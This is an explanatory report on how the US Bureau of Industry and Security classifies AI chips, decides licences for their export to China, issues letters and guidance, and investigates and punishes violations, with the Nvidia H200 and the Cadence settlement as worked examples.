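# How the US Commerce Department Enforces Export Controls on AI Chips: Guidance, Lapses and Corrections

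## The agency, the chips and the licence rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on commercial technology. Since October 2022 its rules have covered the chips used to train and run large AI models, with China as the main target. A company that wants to send such a chip to a controlled buyer must get a licence for the transaction from BIS, which can refuse.

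In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere in the world. On 13 May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. For about a year, exporters could not be sure whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy these chips. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said that a requirement in force since November 2023 had covered those subsidiaries throughout. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Some officials and practitioners go further and hold that the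 requirement had lapsed.

### The statute and the regulations

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, the Act authorises the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce may keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and investigate and punish violations.

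The Act also calls for the agency's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", a phrase that BIS quoted in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments before adopting it, so BIS often issues an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency has considered any public comments. When companies complained about the speed of the first chip controls, BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

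The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for hardware (as opposed to software or technology), and the remaining digits identify the entry. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Other products that contain them, such as some networking and encryption equipment, fall under entries ending in ".z". Together these are the advanced computing items. Goods subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and companies can ship most of them to most places without a licence.

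### What counts as an export

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a server goes from California to Malaysia, then to Indonesia, and then to a new end user within Indonesia, the three steps are an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer. Any of them may require a US licence.

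BIS long treated renting out a chip's computing power differently from shipping the chip. In 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question, concluding that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that before November 2026 the rules did not bar data centres from serving customers to whom the chips could not legally be shipped.

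Many licence requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of some fact, such as who will use the item. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and BIS may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it knew or wilfully avoided finding out. In a 2025 case, BIS alleged that the design-software company Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on a US blacklist, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

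American rules also reach servers that have never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and much of the assembly into servers also happens abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. Since chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. The rule has several versions, each with its own conditions about the product and its destination or user. BIS applied a 2020 version aimed at the Chinese company Huawei to the German manufacturer Bosch. As Miller & Chevalier recount, two Bosch subsidiaries made sensors and software in German plants with equipment derived from US technology. Bosch knew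 that Huawei or its affiliates would receive them, so the products needed American licences. The version for advanced chips, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, now applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats BIS's decision to keep that scope in November 2026 as a major development.

### How to classify a chip

Classification turns mostly on one number, total processing performance (TPP). The full text of ECCN 3A090 appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a technical correction to an earlier rule, and the formula there is:

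TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can therefore multiply the trillions of operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, their results are added together.

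Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, illustrates the calculation. Nvidia advertises about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the main server version. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, but the EAR count only performance without it. Halving the figure gives 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP.

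The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The two numbers together sort chips into a more powerful class, 3A090.a, and a less powerful one, 3A090.b:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
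| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a, so its density does not matter. For chips below that threshold, density can determine the classification. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. With 500 square millimetres, its density is 4.0 and it falls in 3A090.b. With 700, its density is 2.9 and it falls in neither class. Without the density test, a buyer could build a powerful cluster from many small, dense chips, each with a TPP under 4,800.

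A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside both classes if its TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware. Such a chip with a higher TPP may qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if certain conditions are met.

These thresholds date from October 2023 and replaced a more complicated set from the year before. One commenter had told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

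### Where the chip goes, who gets it and what for

Knowing the ECCN is only a start, because the same chip may need a licence for one sale and not for another.

The EAR sort countries into groups, and a destination-based control applies to all items of a given class sent to the listed countries, whoever the buyer is. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and the EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. BIS removed Cambodia from the group in February 2026, after the State Department had taken it off its own list of embargoed destinations.

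BIS has repeatedly changed the list of destinations that require a licence for advanced chips. The 2022 controls concentrated on China. In 2023 BIS extended them to all of D:5 and to groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns, with exemptions for some close partners. The AI Diffusion Rule then made the licence requirement worldwide for the more powerful class of chips. In November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS withdrew the worldwide requirement, returned to the three country groups, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted.

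Export controls based on destination miss a Chinese company that buys through an office in an uncontrolled country. BIS wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that credible public reporting had identified Chinese companies doing this through foreign subsidiaries. The headquarters-based licence requirement, which took effect on 17 November 2023, is meant to stop it. It applies to any buyer "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located. In ordinary usage, the ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a Malaysian holding company owns a firm in Singapore, and a corporation in Beijing owns the holding company, the ultimate parent is the Beijing corporation. The phrase doesn't specify an ownership percentage, so it is harder to apply to joint ventures, whose ownership is divided.

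End-user controls restrict exports to named parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. BIS long applied these controls only to the listed parties themselves. In September 2025 it issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended them to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule within weeks during trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule is easy to confuse with the headquarters-based requirement for advanced chips, since both depend on who owns a company. But the headquarters-based requirement applies to a company with a Chinese parent even if that parent is on no list.

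End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. Since 2022, for instance, an exporter has needed a licence to send certain items for use in a supercomputer in China, even if the buyer isn't on a blacklist.

Four hypothetical sales of H200 servers show how the licence tests work under BIS's 2023 rules. A sale to a company in Beijing needs a licence because of the destination. A sale to an ordinary Singaporean company does not, because Singapore was then outside the controlled groups. A sale to the Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary needs a licence because of where the parent is headquartered, though this requirement became unclear after May 2025. If the Singaporean company buys the servers for itself and rents their computing power to the Beijing company, the rental needs no licence under BIS's interpretation of "export" at the time. BIS did not control large arrangements of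 this kind until November 2026.

### Needing a licence and getting one

Whether a transaction needs a licence is separate from whether BIS will grant one. The EAR set a review policy for each kind of application. An applicant can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other departments weigh the particular transaction. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for shipments to D:5 countries and Macau.

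BIS loosened this policy for some chips in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exports from the United States to users in China or Macau get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 as an example, which is consistent with the TPP of 15,832 calculated above. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies were more likely to apply when they did not face a presumption of denial.

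Exporters still needed a licence, and the relaxation did not extend to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Oddly, an application to send H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai may get case-by-case review, while an application to send the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. Anyone who thought the subsidiary needed no licence would have wrongly concluded that Singapore was the easier destination.

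### The main rules and announcements, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first AI-chip controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- 17 November 2023: The current chip thresholds and the headquarters-based licence requirement take effect.
- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
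- 13 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May.
- 16 January 2025: The foundry due diligence rule, BIS (2025), takes effect, with a presumption that certain advanced chips from contract manufacturers are controlled AI chips.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces by press release that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review begins for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau.
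- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance that the headquarters-based licence requirement still applies.
- 19 November 2026: BIS controls chips for data centres that sell large-scale remote computing to Chinese companies, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

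## How the Bureau tells companies what needs a licence

BIS made the changes listed above through formal rules, a press release and guidance on its website. It also writes to companies privately, either to impose a licence requirement or to answer a question. A rule binds everyone, a letter may bind a single company, and guidance only explains existing duties.

### Rules in the Federal Register

A rule changes the text of the EAR. BIS drafts it and publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. From its effective date, the rule binds anyone who deals in the items it covers, in the United States or abroad. BIS normally amends or withdraws a rule by publishing another one.

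Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to take comments before issuing a rule. It also exempts BIS from the 30-day wait between publishing a final rule and putting it into effect, which section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act imposes on most agencies. When BIS relaxed its licensing policy for the H200, it filed the rule with the Federal Register on 13 January 2026, and the rule took effect on publication two days later. BIS invites comments after publishing an interim final rule, but it did not do so for this one. It also skipped the analysis of effects on small businesses, which agencies must do only when they have to propose a rule first.

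Despite the exemption, the White House's regulatory office had to review the January rule before publication, because BIS classed it as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. Preparing a rule can also take much longer than publishing it. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS's 2026 regulatory plan scheduled the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule for the end of the fiscal year in September. The rescission came about seven weeks late.

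### Is-informed letters

Part 744 of the EAR, which covers end users and end uses, allows BIS to inform a company that certain transactions need a licence because the goods might be put to a forbidden use. A rule in the Federal Register (2008) refers to such "is informed" paragraphs in the controls on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons. Although this legal authority is public, the letters BIS sends under it are not. For AI chips, BIS's stated concern has been supercomputers in China.

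BIS's other private letters include "supplier list" letters, "red flag" letters and requests under a programme called Project Guardian, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). These generally alert a company to a risky foreign party, and BIS expects the company to resolve the warning signs before shipping. An is-informed letter goes further and imposes a licence requirement, which can take effect at once. An older version of part 744 barred exporters from going ahead without a licence even if the goods were already in transit when the notice arrived.

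Nvidia's H20 shows why BIS might want such a tool. Nvidia designed the chip for China, and it fell just below the thresholds in ECCN 3A090. Its advertised speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400 for 3A090.b.1. Its performance density is about 2.9, against 3.2 for 3A090.b.2. But the H20 has fast memory and fast connections to other chips, which are useful in a large cluster, and neither figure measures them.

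According to a securities filing (Nvidia, 2025), the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and the other D:5 countries, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

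Investors learned of this from Nvidia on 15 April. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department then confirmed that AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licences. Nvidia (2025) later put the actual charge, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

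The terms of that letter matter to the later dispute about Chinese subsidiaries. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that, according to an Nvidia official, the guidance of 31 May 2026 changed nothing for the company because a letter had already clearly imposed a licence requirement. The official did not identify the letter, but the April 2025 terms would fit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more memory bandwidth than the H20, and the April 2025 letter covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were. If so, Nvidia needed a licence to sell Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary even if the general rule had lapsed. A server maker or reseller without its own letter had no such duty and had probably never seen Nvidia's.

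In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that shortly after their release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for all customers. BIS partially reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, but it did not think this was one.

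Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, even for a single shipment of chips, but they do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. They had no formal say over this order, although in practice it took two products off the market worldwide. With letters, Kessler said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", which leaves open the possibility of informal consultation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

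BIS can narrow or withdraw a letter as quickly as it issued it, as the Anthropic case shows. Outsiders usually find out only if the recipient or the government chooses to tell them.

### Advisory opinions

A company that is unsure about a planned sale can ask BIS for a classification, which gives the item's ECCN, or for an advisory opinion, which can concern any provision of the EAR. BIS will advise whether a transaction needs a licence and whether it would be likely to grant one. The company must apply in writing and supply model numbers, technical specifications and what it knows about the parties and the end use. Under the EAR, BIS has 14 days to complete a classification and 30 to give an advisory opinion.

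An advisory opinion gives the company some assurance but does not bind BIS to issue a licence later. It covers only the EAR, so the company cannot use it to show that another agency has no jurisdiction over the item. It also depends on the facts in the request, so a second company with a different customer or end use would be unwise to rely on it. The EAR require Commerce, State and Defense to agree on classification requests about whether a component counts as "specially designed", but not on ordinary advisory opinions.

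BIS has published some opinions, including the 2009 one on cloud computing, but it sends most only to the company that asked. It can depart from an opinion in a later one or override it with a rule.

### Guidance, FAQs and press releases

BIS uses guidance documents and lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) to explain how it interprets existing rules. These documents do not amend the EAR, but they can matter in an enforcement case, because a company that has read them will find it harder to argue that it did not know a sale needed a licence.

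The EAR set no clearance procedure for guidance, and BIS can post it quickly. An unsigned paper about the apparent loophole had been circulating in Washington, and BIS published the May 2026 guidance on a Sunday, two days after the date on the paper. BIS can revise guidance just as easily. A letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cites Entity List FAQs that BIS first issued in October 2016 and updated in November 2025.

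Guidance can have direct legal effect when a rule provides for it. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, BIS may disqualify a chip-testing laboratory by sending a letter to an exporter or posting guidance on its website. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they choose another.

A press release is the quickest and least formal of these instruments. BIS can issue one the same day, but it doesn't change the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier called the May 2025 announcement an "informal rescission" followed by "a non-enforcement approach". Whether such an announcement can legally suspend a rule is disputed.

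| Instrument | Who prepares and clears it | Whom it binds | Can the public see it? | Speed | How BIS withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register rule | BIS; the White House reviews significant rules | Everyone | Yes | Often months to prepare; can take effect on publication | Another rule |
| Is-informed letter | BIS or the Commerce Secretary; other departments need not sign off | The recipient | Only if someone discloses it | Can take effect at once | Another notice to the recipient |
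| Advisory opinion | BIS, at a company's request | No one; it gives BIS's view of one case | Sometimes | 30 days on paper | A later opinion or a rule |
| Guidance or FAQ | BIS | No one by itself | Yes | Days | Editing or removing the page |
| Press release | BIS | No one by itself; its power to suspend a rule is disputed | Yes | Same day | Another announcement or a rule |

### From application to decision

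If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies through BIS's online system. The procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, a part of the EAR, which gives the government 90 calendar days from registration to decide an application or refer it to the President. The deadlines for the individual steps add up to exactly that:

| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 |
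| Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the President | 5 |

Few applications should need all of these steps. BIS can return an application within the first nine days if the sale needs no licence, and the other departments can waive their review of routine cases. A department that wants BIS to refuse a licence must cite a legal basis. Under the EAR, a department that doesn't respond within 30 days counts as having no objection.

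The system makes it harder at each stage for a department to keep objecting. The chair of the Operating Committee considers the departments' views but decides alone. A department then has five days to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in such a post) must make the appeal. The head of the department must make the next appeal, which goes to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce. A career analyst at the Defense Department can therefore object to a sale, but can't block it for long without support from political appointees.

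A decision can take longer than 90 days because the count pauses while an applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while US officials abroad check that a buyer is genuine. If BIS intends to refuse, it must generally explain why and say what changes might alter its decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

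A licence covers only the goods, parties and end uses described in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and usually lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, and the exporter must pass these on in writing to the parties they apply to. If the applicant made a false or misleading statement, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice, and can order the return of goods in transit.

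The review policy changes what reviewers assume at the start, but not these steps. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception, which case-by-case review does not require. BIS can still approve licences under a presumption of denial. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), BIS approved licences for the H200 and similar chips between December 2025 and May 2026. It did not replace the presumption until 15 January, so it apparently granted some of these licences while the presumption still applied.

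### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process each of the roughly 30,500 licence applications it handled in 2025, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The average was 60 days in 2024. In fiscal 2023 it was 38 days, for nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS says the 2025 average was well within the 90-day limit and notes that the government shut down for 43 days that year. But the shutdown can't explain most of the slowdown since 2023, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

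Chip exporters report longer waits. According to Transport Topics, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found average waits far above BIS's 38-day figure for 2023. Semiconductor exports were overrepresented in its sample. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), an association of American companies that trade with China, some respondents had applications pending for one to two years. Most (56 percent) said comparable applications used to take one to three months.

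These organisations represent or surveyed companies that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. But BIS's average covers only applications it has finished processing, so one that has been waiting for two years doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it.

### What an H200 exporter must show

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must first show that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800. The other chip that BIS named, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, which suggests that BIS set the limits to include it. Nvidia's more advanced B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of roughly 36,000 and doesn't qualify. BIS also said in its summary of the rule that a chip must already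 have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A company therefore can't design a new chip for China to fit the limits, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

BIS measures the 50 percent cap on volume in total TPP, which for a single model is the same as counting chips. The American total on which the cap depends runs from the model's first commercial shipment, which makes the cap more generous than if the total ran from the start of the year. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States since launch, it could export up to 500,000, and each further American sale would raise the limit. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed to make comparable or better chips for them.

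The laboratory that checks each shipment before export may test a sample from each batch. It must test them in the United States and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. The H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The relaxed policy also covers only exports from the United States, so an application to send the chips straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial. The chips incur a 25 percent tariff when they pass through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

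The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and that no party on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access
- obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and describe the buyer's physical security
- list any intended cloud customers located in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or with a parent company there
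- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that no one will pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees

An American seller can check a chip's speed much more easily than it can check who logs in to a data centre in China, so it relies on the buyer for most facts about users. BIS promised to confirm the certifications "routinely", using any methods it considers appropriate, but did not commit to inspections. It also estimated that the extra 100 applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each, which seems implausibly low given the list of conditions.

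An exporter who can't provide the certifications may still apply, but under a presumption of denial.

### What became of H200 sales

Licence decisions are normally confidential, but Congress can release them. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published BIS records on Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

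The approvals include 150,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, counting subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr noted that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS cleared their licences.

On the same day, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. That would not necessarily break the rules, because the chair of the Operating Committee may decide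 against a department, and the decision stands if the department does not appeal within five days. Telling staff to ignore an objection without sending the case to the committee would be more serious, because it would deny the department its right to appeal.

Few deliveries followed approval at first. The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. By then the main obstacle was China's own import restrictions, which were meant to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Most of what each company could buy under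 its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne carried a Reuters estimate that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

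The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's sales had included all 600,000 chips, the price would have been $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia recorded most of those chips in some other way or the estimate is too high. Under the EAR, any chips that did arrive in Hong Kong have already been exported to China, even if no company on the mainland can use them yet.

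## How violations are investigated and punished

The licensing system works only if exporters apply for a licence when they need one. Export Enforcement, a division of BIS, looks for companies that ship without a required licence or lie to get one. Its special agents can make arrests and carry out searches, its analysts look for suspicious shipments, and its export control officers visit buyers abroad.

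### How BIS learns of a violation

Many cases start with a tip from a competitor, an employee or a bank. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and BIS analysts can search those reports. Other agencies pass on intelligence, and companies sometimes report their own violations.

Investigators also use shipping data. For most exports that need a licence or are worth more than $2,500, the exporter must file an electronic record of the product, its value, the recipient and the destination. An analyst might notice that a trading company founded last year has bought $50 million of servers. But exporters file these records only for goods that leave the United States, so a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia doesn't appear in them, even though it is subject to the EAR.

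BIS can also conduct an end-use check, in which an officer visits a company before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the business is genuine, or after a shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The officer needs the host government's consent, and in China visits go through the Ministry of Commerce. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for cases where a government obstructs a check. After 60 days, BIS begins to put the company on a watch list called the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it begins to move the company to the Entity List.

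### From investigation to settlement

Once they have a suspect, agents can interview witnesses, subpoena documents and, with a judge's approval, search premises. If BIS believes that another violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days. BIS can renew the order.

If the evidence is weak or the matter trivial, BIS closes the case or sends a warning letter. In the letter, BIS says it believes the company broke the rules but will not seek a penalty. The letter is not a formal finding, but BIS can take it into account if the company offends again.

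For more serious violations, BIS sends a proposed charging letter, and the two sides usually negotiate a settlement. If they can't agree, BIS can bring the case before an administrative law judge, whose decision goes to the under secretary for review. Few large companies let a case get that far. A settlement lets them limit the damage to their export business and spares BIS from having to prove its interpretation of the rules.

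Section 764.5 of the EAR gives companies credit for voluntary self-disclosure of violations, but only if the disclosure arrives before BIS or another US agency has learned much the same information from another source. For a significant violation, the company sends BIS an initial notification and then has 180 days to supply a full account. It can report minor or technical violations in a shorter form, and BIS aims to resolve those within 60 days. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation counts against the company.

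The guidelines set a starting point for the penalty, which BIS then adjusts for matters such as cooperation and the quality of the compliance programme. The dollar figures below are for a single illegal sale worth $10 million:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value of the sale ($5 million) | Up to the value of the sale ($10 million) |
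| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum ($10 million) | Up to the legal maximum ($20 million) |

Disclosure therefore halves the starting point for the penalty, but the company gives up the chance that BIS would never have found the violation. Once a company discovers an illegal sale, it may not service, finance or otherwise deal with the goods without BIS's permission. If it keeps supporting the customer, it commits a second violation, this time knowingly.

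### Penalties and intent

The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For a large sale of AI servers, the limit is therefore twice the transaction value. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction in goods subject to the EAR and could harm a chip or server maker more than a fine would.

Civil liability is generally strict, so BIS doesn't have to show that the exporter knew it needed a licence. Some licence requirements depend on what the exporter knows, but the headquarters-based requirement for advanced chips does not. In principle, a seller could therefore be liable even if its customer had hidden a Chinese parent company, although BIS would probably treat a deceived seller leniently.

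An export violation is a crime only if it is wilful. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew which regulation it broke. Each violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS cannot prosecute, so it refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, and the two often investigate together. Prosecutors can add charges such as conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States or conspiracy to defraud the United States, each punishable by up to five years in prison.

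The government has five years from the violation to bring either kind of case. In 2024, Congress extended the period to ten years for sanctions violations, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act. Investigations often take longer than five years, so BIS asks companies to agree to suspend the deadline and counts their agreement in their favour. Without such an agreement, the government has until June 2030 to bring charges over a sale made in June 2025.

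### Cases against companies

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much intent and disclosure affect the outcome. The first was against Cadence, a design-software company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent products 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university. Cadence admitted to BIS that employees of the subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes.

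On 28 July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and to settle with BIS for a $95 million penalty. The Justice Department and BIS credited part of each payment against the other's fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*. The net total was more than $140.6 million, according to the department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). Cadence got no credit for self-disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation. *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that Cadence had not proactively produced relevant communications or arranged interviews with employees in China.

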